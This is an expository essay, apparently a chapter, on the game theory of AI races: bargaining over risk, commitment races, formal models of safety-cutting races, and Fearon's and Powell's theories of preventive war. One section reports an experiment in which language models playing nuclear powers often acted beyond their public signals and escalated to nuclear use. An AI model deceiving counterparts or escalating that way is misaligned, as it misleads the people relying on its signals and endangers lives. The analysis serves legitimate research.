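How much risk each side will accept depends on what it could gain and lose. Suppose the leader and the laggard are arguing over whether the leader gets 65 of the 100 or 55, with the rest going to the laggard, and a disaster would leave each with −100. The leader would gain 10 by winning the argument, but a disaster would leave it 165 worse off than winning. If running a risk were sure to make the laggard give in, the leader would accept a risk of up to 10/165, or about 6.1 percent. By the same reasoning, the laggard would accept slightly more, up to 10/145, or about 6.9 percent, because it has less to lose.

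The political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of contests in which states choose between giving in and raising the risk further. If each state knew how much risk the other would accept, the one with the lower limit would give in at once and there would be no danger. The danger arises because neither is certain of the other's limit, so each may continue in the hope that the other will stop first. The state with the higher limit does not always win.

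An AI race could become a contest of this kind without anyone planning it. Each cut in safety work raises the chance of an accident or loss of control, even if nobody intends one. But the danger puts pressure only on those who believe in it. If the laggard puts the risk at 8 percent and the leader puts it at 1 percent, only the laggard has reason to give in. A developer that dismisses the risk therefore has a bargaining advantage, even if it is wrong. Schelling made the same point about adversaries who cannot understand a threat of mutual destruction. Stopping an AI race may also fail to remove the danger, because the systems already built would still exist.

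### The power to commit helps promises and extortion

Treaties depend on promises that the parties would otherwise have reason to break. Hammond and colleagues expect people to build AI systems that can make credible commitments, because such systems would be useful partners. For instance, a system could commit to erasing private information from its memory, which people cannot do. An AI inspector might check a rival's training records and then delete everything it learned except whether the rival had complied.

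They call the power to commit "dual-use" because it also makes threats credible. Extortion needs both a threat and a promise. Ransomware works better if the attacker can guarantee that victims who pay will get their data back. Similarly, the leader would pay more to avert an embargo if the laggard could promise never to threaten it again. Without that promise, the leader faces the repeated demands that Schwarz and Sonin describe. Any device that makes a treaty on AI more reliable could also make extortion more profitable.

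A leader's promise to share its wealth after it becomes dominant is weak, because nobody may then be able to enforce it. A company's safety pledge is also weak if the company loses nothing by breaking it.

Hammond and colleagues suggest keeping people in control of high-stakes decisions and restricting the commitments that AI systems can make. These safeguards conflict with credibility, since a threat may be believable only if no person can stop it. Hammond and colleagues also propose making each AI agent identifiable so that it can build a reputation. This might favour cooperation over coercion, because an agent can gain a reputation for carrying out threats that also harm itself only by accepting that harm and escaping punishment.

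### Commitment races

If the side that commits first gets the better deal, both sides have a reason to hurry. Schelling described two parties who bargain by letter. Signing an offer binds the sender, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. Each may sign before hearing from the other, so if their offers are incompatible, there is no sale. A party known to be unreachable has an advantage, because news of the other's commitment can't deter it from making its own.

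*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this logic to advanced AI. It considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and disregard how a situation came about. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in, and it usually gives in to credible threats itself. If two of these agents play chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, but they crash if both do it at once.

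How much an agent knows about its rival when it commits matters more than how early it commits. Each side wants to commit before it learns anything that would make it give way, which means committing before it has thought the matter through. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that have each resolved to punish bullying. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which sets each side's gain in proportion to the most it could gain. Years later they meet, disagree about what is fair and go to war.

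Such a clash can occur even if neither side is greedy. In the example of the leader and the laggard, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give the leader 65 and the laggard 35. But suppose that no agreement can give the laggard more than 40, perhaps because the leader's legislature would reject it. The Nash solution stays the same. The most the leader could gain over racing is still 50, but the most the laggard could gain falls from 50 to 30, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes 71.25 to 28.75. If the leader has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the laggard to the Nash solution, they claim a total of 106.25, but there is only 100 to divide.

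Critics of the idea reply that a side can refuse to reward such commitments. Suppose the laggard considers a split of 65 to 35 fair, and the leader commits itself to demanding 75. The laggard could accept with a probability slightly below 71 percent and otherwise let the talks fail. The leader would get 75 if the laggard accepted but only 40 if the talks failed and they raced, so it would expect slightly less than 65 on average. It would therefore do better to ask for 65 than to commit early to demanding 75.

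However, the laggard can expect only about 20.7 under this policy of refusal, compared with 25 if it always accepted. The policy is therefore itself a commitment to do something the laggard would rather not do when the time comes, and it deters the leader only if the leader learns of it before making its demand. The two sides may also disagree about what division is fair, in which case each will sometimes refuse offers the other considers reasonable. The objection shows that the sides can avoid a commitment race, but only if they have compatible ideas of fairness or time to discover that they do not.

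Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is large. He concedes that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but expects AI systems to find commitment easier because they could alter their own code. Governments change their minds more easily than such a system would, and they can withdraw from a treaty between signing and ratifying it. The danger for governments would grow if they handed decisions to systems that could not withdraw.

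### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Experiments can partly show how current AI systems handle threats. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline.

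On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The action did not have to match the signal, and neither model saw the other's choice before making its own. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and told only the model whose action it had changed.

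The models' signals matched their actions about 70 percent of the time overall. The rate was 72 to 75 percent for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50 percent for Gemini. Claude's signals were accurate 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled 70 percent of the time. Its opponents did not adapt, although they had a record of its earlier moves.

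In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents took advantage, and it lost all four of these games against other models. Its promises of restraint were reliable, but they did not protect it without a believable threat. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. Two of those games ended with GPT-5.2 at the level of all-out nuclear war. Payne attributes both outcomes to the accident rule, though some of the paper's footnotes record them as choices.

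Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight options involving a concession. Credibility did not reliably prevent escalation either. Two copies of Claude that rated each other as highly credible reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2, also with high ratings, played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

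These results don't show how often governments keep their word or give in to nuclear threats. The rules awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, in proportion to the gap, so a side could lose by conceding. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. No voters could punish a broken promise, and nobody would die if a bluff failed. The scenarios also varied along with the deadlines, which makes the deadlines' effect hard to isolate. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. The results are more relevant to a government that takes advice from such a model, since GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games was a poor guide to its behavior under a deadline.

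## What happens without an agreement: models of the race

The running example assumes that racing gives the leader 40 and the laggard 10. Several researchers have tried to derive the losses from racing instead of assuming them. They specify what each developer wants and how much rushing adds to the danger, then calculate how much safety each would choose without an agreement.

### A race in which safety costs speed

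In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out a simple model that later researchers have extended. In the model, several teams race to build transformative AI, which gives its first owner a lasting advantage. Each team has a random capability between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

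The winner's system then works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.6 has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster that affects every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Enmity, written e, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe win. A team that loses to a safe rival gets a payoff of 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster, as it is for the American government in Katzke and Futerman's example. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success.

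In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that enmity can be high even without hatred, because two states are already rivals or because the technology would give the winner a great deal of power. They doubt that the United States would have taken the same risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain, or that even bitter rivals would cut many corners to build a slightly better fighter jet.

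### How much safety a lead allows

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can accept second place, which is worth (1 − e) × s because the leader succeeds with probability s. Or it can overtake, but only by setting its own safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth just under s − Δ.

The laggard overtakes if s − Δ is more than (1 − e) × s, which means if s is more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

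min(1, Δ/e),

which is Δ/e or full safety, whichever is lower. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With enmity of 0.5 it chooses 0.6, and the chance is 40 percent. If it tried 0.8 in the second case, the laggard could get 0.4 by staying behind or almost 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can be fully safe.

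The laggard never wins this race, but its readiness to cut corners keeps the leader's safety low. Both would gain if the laggard promised not to overtake and the leader finished at full safety. If they could make a binding deal that included payments, the Nash solution would divide that gain as follows:

| Lead of 0.3 | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster in the race | 70% | 40% |
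| Race payoffs (leader, laggard) | 0.3, 0 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| Payoffs if the leader finishes safely | 1, 0 | 1, 0.5 |
| Surplus from a deal | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Nash division | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.9, 0.6 |

In both columns the leader ends up ahead by exactly 0.3, the size of its lead, but the payment it makes differs. The payment is only 0.1 when the laggard's enmity is 0.5, because the laggard already benefits from the leader's safety. It rises to 0.35 when enmity is 1, because the laggard then gets nothing from a safe win by the leader.

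### Knowing where the rivals stand

The calculation so far assumes that every team knows every other team's capability as well as its own. Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know even their own. The table applies their formulas to two teams. Capability varies widely in the left column, so it matters more than corner-cutting, and varies little in the right column.

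| What the teams know | Capabilities from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to take risks, and if it would have won anyway, giving up safety only adds danger. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weaker still. When all capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks if a rival is close behind. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity and the range of capabilities are low, as in the right column.

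According to a footnote in the 2013 paper, the assumption that developers know nothing about their own prospects was close to the state of AI research at the time. Organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which route would work. Emery-Xu and his co-authors treat this assumption as an extreme case, because states usually have at least some idea of how to build the technology they are pursuing.

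Adding teams usually raises the risk. If enmity is 1 and capabilities run from 0 to 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 67 to 83 percent when capabilities are public and from 50 to 80 percent when nobody knows them. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 4, five teams are slightly safer than two (4.0 percent against 4.7), because the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak and therefore reckless. So merging projects would normally reduce the risk, but how much depends on what the teams know.

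### Adding luck

In this model the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, and Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Two states have scores k₁ and k₂, again capability minus safety, and the first wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A lead of 0.3 in the scores gives a 65 percent chance of winning when m is 2 and a 95 percent chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and his co-authors.

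Decisive races are generally more dangerous. States don't give up safety if doing so would hardly change their odds of winning, and as m approaches 0 they choose full safety.

Luck also changes the effect of information. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they can find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut corners on safety. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44, secrecy is more dangerous when m is below about 6, and publicity is more dangerous above that, where luck matters less. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.3 has an 86 percent chance of winning. However, secrecy can have only a small advantage in decisive races. For the same enmity and capabilities, the formulas without luck put the risk just under 50 percent with either secrecy or publicity.

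This suggests that states should disclose more while progress is uncertain and less near the finish. Nobody can observe m, so Emery-Xu and his co-authors propose using researchers' confidence as a clue to it. They take the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. American spending rose sharply, and in their reading safety received less weight. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which raised enmity, so we can't tell from this example how much of the change came from reduced uncertainty and how much from enmity.

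The paper's other cases have similar limits. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. A false belief about who was behind clearly drove this race. But the missile counts show faster production, whereas the model is about less careful development. The paper gives one historical case for each combination of gap size (large or small) and information (public or private), which is enough to illustrate the theory but not to test it.

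Two of its extensions seem closer to AI. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but AI developers release many systems before any developer reaches a decisive milestone, and a system from the eventual loser could do great harm. When the loser's safety matters too, each side takes less care, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to a rival it may lose to. If both contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 1 and neither knows its own capability, the level of safety can fall by half. In the other extension, the states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and a state becomes less careful when its rival minds one less than it does.

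### Whether a wider lead is safer

In the public-information model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a wider lead either reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a wider lead can either reduce or increase the danger.

Their race takes place over many periods. Each developer has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology. In each period it can wait or deploy any version its knowledge allows, and at the end of the period it may advance a level by chance. The most powerful version it can deploy carries the highest risk of disaster. A version one level below the limit of its knowledge is weaker but safer, and a developer at the third level can deploy without danger. Losing lowers a developer's payoff by e, and a disaster lowers both sides' payoffs by 1, where e is less than 1.

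If every developer waited, one would eventually reach the third level and all risk would be avoided. But a developer can do better by launching the weaker version early. When two developers are tied at the second level, each has an even chance of losing the race, so its expected loss is e/2, where e is enmity. An early launch has a probability p of ending the race at once, including a probability d of disaster. If the other developer is waiting, launching early is the better choice when p × e/2 is greater than d. With a 40 percent chance of ending the race and a 1 percent chance of disaster, any enmity above 0.05 is enough to favor an early launch.

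A laggard at the first level faces a harder choice, because the same weak version is at the limit of its knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, launching that version carries an 11 percent risk for the laggard and a 1 percent risk for a developer at the second level. If enmity is moderate or the weak version is unlikely to succeed, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up and starts to compete. If enmity is high and the weak version works fairly well, the laggard launches despite the 11 percent risk. In that case, catching up would make the race safer, because the laggard could launch something equally powerful with a 1 percent risk.

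The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capability makes a team faster, and a team that catches up only puts more pressure on the leader. In Stafford and colleagues' model, knowledge also makes a given system safer to deploy. The second assumption seems more realistic, although a new AI system may also bring dangers that nobody learned about from the old one. If knowledge does make systems safer, a chip embargo could increase the danger by leaving a hostile laggard behind but still able to compete. A more severe embargo might make the laggard give up, and a milder one might let it catch up. Stafford and colleagues warn against choosing policy on this basis alone and suggest that reducing enmity may work better, since higher enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

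It also finds that safety research can backfire. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both developers always deploy their most powerful version if doing so carries a risk below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. An improvement that cut the risk from 18 to 16 percent could therefore raise the total chance of disaster, because the laggard would no longer wait. A large enough improvement would outweigh this effect. The calculation assumes that developers settle on the safest equilibrium available, which real rivals might not do.

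*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a student's draft, adds economic growth to the model of Armstrong and his co-authors. In this version, each unit of AI use raises growth by 10 percent and the risk of extinction by 1 percent. If the loser consumes 30 percent less than the winner, a lead of 3.6 units is enough for the leader to act as a planner serving everyone would. With half that lead, humanity's chance of survival falls from 67 percent to 25 percent. Even the planner accepts a one in three chance of extinction, because consumption would grow 55-fold. Anyone who rejects that trade will want a much larger margin of safety than Currie calls efficient.

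In Currie's model, making AI more dangerous can improve the outcome. A laggard can overtake the leader only by taking more risk than the leader does, and this becomes less attractive as the technology becomes more dangerous.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that a larger disaster does nothing to deter a race. Two players can each deploy AGI at a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and brings the first to deploy a value V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D. If the second player gets none of the prize, the payoffs are:

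- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

With invented figures of I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 100, the threshold for deploying is 20. If V is 80, deploying is worth 40 − 50 − 10 = −20, but waiting is worth −50. Deploying has a positive value only if V is above 120. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, from 20 to 120, the suicide region. If D doubles to 200, the region extends from 20 to 220. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of V over which deploying is a bad idea, but it doesn't make either player more hesitant to deploy.

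Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. There π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, and a state that waits keeps the peace, which is worth 0. Striking first then pays only if V is above

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With the same figures the threshold is 120, and it rises to 220 if the losses from war double. The two formulas differ only because nothing happens to a player that waits in the nuclear case, while in the AI case its rival deploys, with the same chance of disaster.

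So the result depends on how likely the rival is to deploy and how dangerous that deployment would be. The table shows how valuable AGI must be before a player with a 50 percent chance of causing disaster prefers to deploy, as these assumptions are changed one at a time.

| What the player expects if it waits | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival surely deploys, with a 50% chance of disaster | 20 | 20 |
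| The rival surely deploys, with a 40% chance of disaster | 40 | 60 |
| The rival surely deploys, with a 60% chance of disaster | 0 | Below 0 |
| The rival deploys half the time, with a 50% chance of disaster | 70 | 120 |
| Nobody deploys | 120 | 220 |

The size of the disaster matters in every row except the top one. If the rival may hold back, or would deploy something safer, a worse disaster makes waiting more attractive. In Tan's model, more time spent on safety research raises the chance that a system is safe, so a rival that deployed a year later should be less dangerous. The formula leaves this out because it compares deploying and waiting at the same moment, which is reasonable only if the rival is about to deploy anyway.

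Having many rivals makes Tan's assumption more plausible. If each of five rivals independently has a 50 percent chance of deploying, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will. The threshold is then about 23, and doubling the disaster raises it only to about 26. But rivals' decisions are probably not independent, since each may be racing because the others are. Tan's comparison takes their deployment as given, so it can't show whether all of them might hold back together.

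Tan also considers a player that thinks its rival is less careful, as in the middle row of the table. Two rivals can both think this, but at most one can be right. The worse the possible disaster, the keener such a player is to deploy, because it sees itself as preventing a greater danger. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Giving the second player a share of the prize works much like lowering enmity. The threshold doubles from 20 to 40 if the second player gets a quarter of the prize, and neither player would gain by being first if it gets half. Monitoring has a mixed effect, as information does in the other models. Tan expects it to calm the leader while the rival is still far from deployment, but to make a laggard rush to launch if it sees that the leader is about to finish.

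### What the models leave out

All these models give a prize to whoever finishes first and assume that safety work slows developers down. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. For example, a company can't easily sell an assistant that ignores instructions. Developers would do this safety work even in a race, so the models apply only to precautions that protect others without improving the product.

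In the original model, all the danger comes from rivalry, because a team without competitors would gain nothing by cutting corners and would choose full safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a danger that doesn't depend on rivalry. The cost of automating work is falling quickly, but people can check only so much of what AI systems do. Firms may therefore profit from deploying systems they haven't checked even when there is no prize for being first, and an agreement to stop racing would not remove this danger.

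The value of a deal would then be lower than the models imply. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, suppose the leader would choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 1 if nobody threatened to overtake it. The two sides would have 1.2 between them instead of 1.5, and the surplus over racing would be 0.3 instead of 0.6.

In these models, each developer is also a single decision-maker who knows how much danger a shortcut adds. Real developers disagree about the danger, sometimes within the same company. Employees can object or resign, and governments can intervene. A developer that underestimates the danger would take more risk than the formulas predict, while one that fears public anger or a lawsuit would take less.

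The results in these papers are mathematical, and their examples of real developers are mostly illustrations. Tan cites the resignation of safety researchers at OpenAI in 2024 and the closure of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly capable systems. These events fit a race in which developers sacrifice safety for speed, but they would also fit an internal dispute about which safety research was worth doing. A company's claim that it must lead because its rivals are careless is weak evidence of its motives, since the claim is also good publicity. A better test would compare how long developers examine a system before release when a rival is close and when it is far behind. If the model of Armstrong and his co-authors is right, testing should get shorter as the gap closes.

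The Manhattan Project, which Emery-Xu and colleagues use as an example of a dangerous race, provides evidence both for and against the models. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one, which is how a developer in the models would behave. But Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The scientists tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

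## Shifts in power and the temptation to attack first

In the race models, a laggard can cut corners on safety or accept second place. A lagging state could also attack the leader's data centres, or the leader itself, before the race ends. The main account of when a rational state would do so comes from the study of war.

### Why war is a puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that wars are costly. Two states that roughly agree on how a war would end could accept a similar outcome without fighting, and both would save the cost. A full explanation of a war therefore has to show what prevented a deal that both states would have preferred, not just that one of them expected to gain from fighting.

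In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1. The first would win a war with probability p, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side c. The first state can expect p − c from a war, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. The second can expect 1 − p − c, so it prefers any deal that leaves the first with less than p + c. Every division between

p − c and p + c

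is therefore better than war for both. If p is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the first state can get anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

War is the disagreement point, and the surplus is 2c, the combined loss the two sides avoid by not fighting. The Nash solution gives the first state p, so military strength affects the division even if nobody fights.

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker that suffers the harm from its wars and does not enjoy gambling. Fearon leaves out leaders who gain from wars while their citizens suffer, though he thinks they are very important in practice. Such leaders could matter in AI too, since a president or company head who would personally control a superintelligence might take risks that would be foolish for the country.

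### Three obstacles to a deal

Fearon finds three reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose both states put their own chance of winning at 65 percent. Each then expects 0.55 from a war after subtracting the costs of fighting, and no division of a prize worth 1 can give both that much.

Rivals could compare what they know, but neither has reason to believe the other. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew much more about the two armies than Russia did. Russia would have dismissed a claim that Japan's forces were good, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Cyber weapons pose the same difficulty, since a state that proves it can break into a rival's data centre also shows the rival what to repair. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a state might enter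 a crisis without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its systems, so both sides would expect to win.

States can also misjudge how much a war would cost the other side. Suppose the first state has an even chance of winning and a cost of 0.1, but knows only that its rival's cost is between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. If it can make one final demand, its best choice is 0.65. A rival whose cost is below 0.15 will fight, so the chance of war is 37.5 percent. Demanding 0.5 would avoid war, but demanding 0.65 brings slightly more on average (about 0.56). Letting the rival describe its costs beforehand wouldn't help, because any rival would say they were low.

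Another possible obstacle is that the thing in dispute can't be divided. Fearon finds this less convincing, since states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, or take turns. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that even when the prize is indivisible, both sides would do better with a lottery at the same odds as war, because war also allocates the prize partly by chance but destroys some of its value. The problem is that the loser of the lottery might refuse to hand over the prize. If the prize were a decisive strategic advantage in AI, nobody could easily make the loser give up its research.

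Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a case of Fearon's remaining obstacle, the commitment problem. In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon's simplest example is two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to shoot without a sheriff to enforce the promise.

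States are in this position when attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose each has a 65 percent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 35 percent chance if it strikes second. Striking first is then worth 0.55 to each, so again no division can satisfy both, even though they agree on all the figures. If the chances are 55 and 45 percent, the only stable deals give each state between 0.45 and 0.55, which is half the original range. Fearon doubts that any real first-strike advantage has been large enough to rule out peace by itself, even in 1914. He thinks such an advantage mainly makes other causes of war more dangerous by leaving less room for a deal.

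None of these obstacles makes war certain. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and chance partly determines whether a particular crisis ends in fighting.

### When one side is about to become much stronger

A commitment problem also arises when power is shifting, and this case matters most for AI. Suppose a leader and a laggard have 1 to divide each year for ten years. War would cost each side 0.1 a year for the rest of the period, and the winner would take everything else. The leader has a 50 percent chance of winning a war in the first year and, thanks to better AI, a 90 percent chance from the second year on. Both sides value every year equally.

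If the laggard attacks in the first year, it can expect (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4.0. To prevent the attack, the leader has to offer at least as much in peace. It can give up the whole of the first year's 1. From the second year on, however, it could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a year by fighting, so it can't credibly promise to accept less. That leaves at most 0.2 a year for the laggard, and the most that peace can give it is

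1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8.

So no deal holds, and the laggard attacks. The war leaves each side with 4.0, whereas an equal split every year would have given each 5.0. Both sides know this, but the leader would have no reason to keep to that split once it was stronger.

If the leader's chance of winning rises only to 60 percent, it can credibly promise the laggard up to 0.5 a year, and peace can be worth as much as 5.5 to the laggard. A deal is possible only if the leader's chance stays below about 77 percent, and even then it isn't assured, because the leader might take more than it needs to. In Fearon's version of the model, the stronger side leaves the weaker one only what it could get by fighting. The table compares the two cases. In both, attacking in the first year is worth 4.0 to the laggard.

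| Leader's chance of winning from year two | Most that peace can give the laggard | Peace if the leader later takes all it can |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 77% | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 1.0 |

If the leader takes all it can, the laggard attacks when the leader's chance of winning is set to rise above about 57 percent, instead of 77 percent. Even a rise to 60 percent then leads to war. Whether a moderate shift leads to war therefore depends on how the laggard expects the leader to behave later.

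The laggard in this example misjudges nothing and need not expect the leader ever to attack. Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger. He finds some of this reasoning in 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would push harder there. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

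Powell found that the same condition explains several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. In the example, fighting is worth 4.0 to the leader in the first year and 7.2 from the second year on, a rise of 3.2. The surplus is only 2.0, the amount the two sides would lose by fighting for ten years. If the leader's chance of winning rose only to 77 percent, the rise in the value of fighting would equal the surplus.

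The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 percent in equal steps over the ten years. In the second year it is only about 54 percent, so the leader could then get 4.0 by fighting over the gains from the remaining nine years. It can credibly promise to leave the other 5.0 to the laggard. The laggard can then get up to 6.0 from peace, including the 1 from the first year, compared with 4.0 from attacking.

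The same logic applies when states are dividing something that is itself a source of power, such as strategic territory or chips. A state that gives up some of its chips today will be in a weaker position to refuse the next demand. In a model that Powell discusses, states avoid war if each small concession changes the balance of power only a little, but a concession that suddenly changes it a lot can make war the better choice. If war destroys a fifth of everything at stake, the balance has to shift by at least 25 percentage points at once to ensure a war between patient states.

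The danger from AI depends on whether capability grows steadily or jumps. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that large and rapid economic shifts in power are exceedingly rare. Slow adoption of AI by armies and industries would fit this pattern, but an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly improve their own successors, would be an exception. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this possibility and argues that there is a significant risk of war shortly before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

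Fearon also argues that a rising state can avoid a preventive attack by handing over some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they made gains and let rivals take territory in compensation. In AI, the equivalent would be sharing technology.

### Whether AI would cancel nuclear deterrence

The more a war would cost, the larger the shift in power a laggard will tolerate. In the ten-year example, raising the cost of war from 0.1 to about 0.16 a year for each side is enough to make a deal possible, even if the leader's chance of winning rises to 90 percent. Above about 0.21 a year, a deal is possible even if the leader becomes certain to win, because war would still be costly for the leader.

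A nuclear war could do far more damage than that. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so AI is much less likely to cause a war between them as long as each can retaliate. Some analysts fear that AI could end this protection by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making possible a missile defence that stops every missile. In the example, a leader sure to win unharmed would have no reason to leave the laggard anything. The laggard would then attack in the first year unless it expected the damage it suffered from war to exceed 0.4 a year, four fifths of its expected winnings.

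In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not give any state a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody could test a solution under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with an enormous economic and military lead therefore could not safely invade a nuclear rival. Fearon is more worried that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

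The point about testing seems especially strong. An attacker would have to destroy almost every warhead on its first attempt, against an opponent trying to deceive it. Even a more intelligent attacker would need evidence of where the submarines are. But Fearon's argument is less secure against a true superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that people trying to judge whether such a system could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them.

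Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. Mueller, in the same collection, argues that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Fearon's 1995 model measures the laggard's cost of war relative to what is at stake, so this relative cost is low for a government that considers foreign domination almost as bad as nuclear war, even if the war would kill millions.

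The contributors disagree about whether faster progress would make such a mistake more likely. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and that a quicker and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. Powell's theory gives another reason to doubt Kreps's view, because better information prevents wars that result from miscalculation but can't solve a commitment problem. Powell's example is Britain, which went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted. A laggard that could see exactly how close its rival was to a decisive advantage might have a stronger reason to attack.

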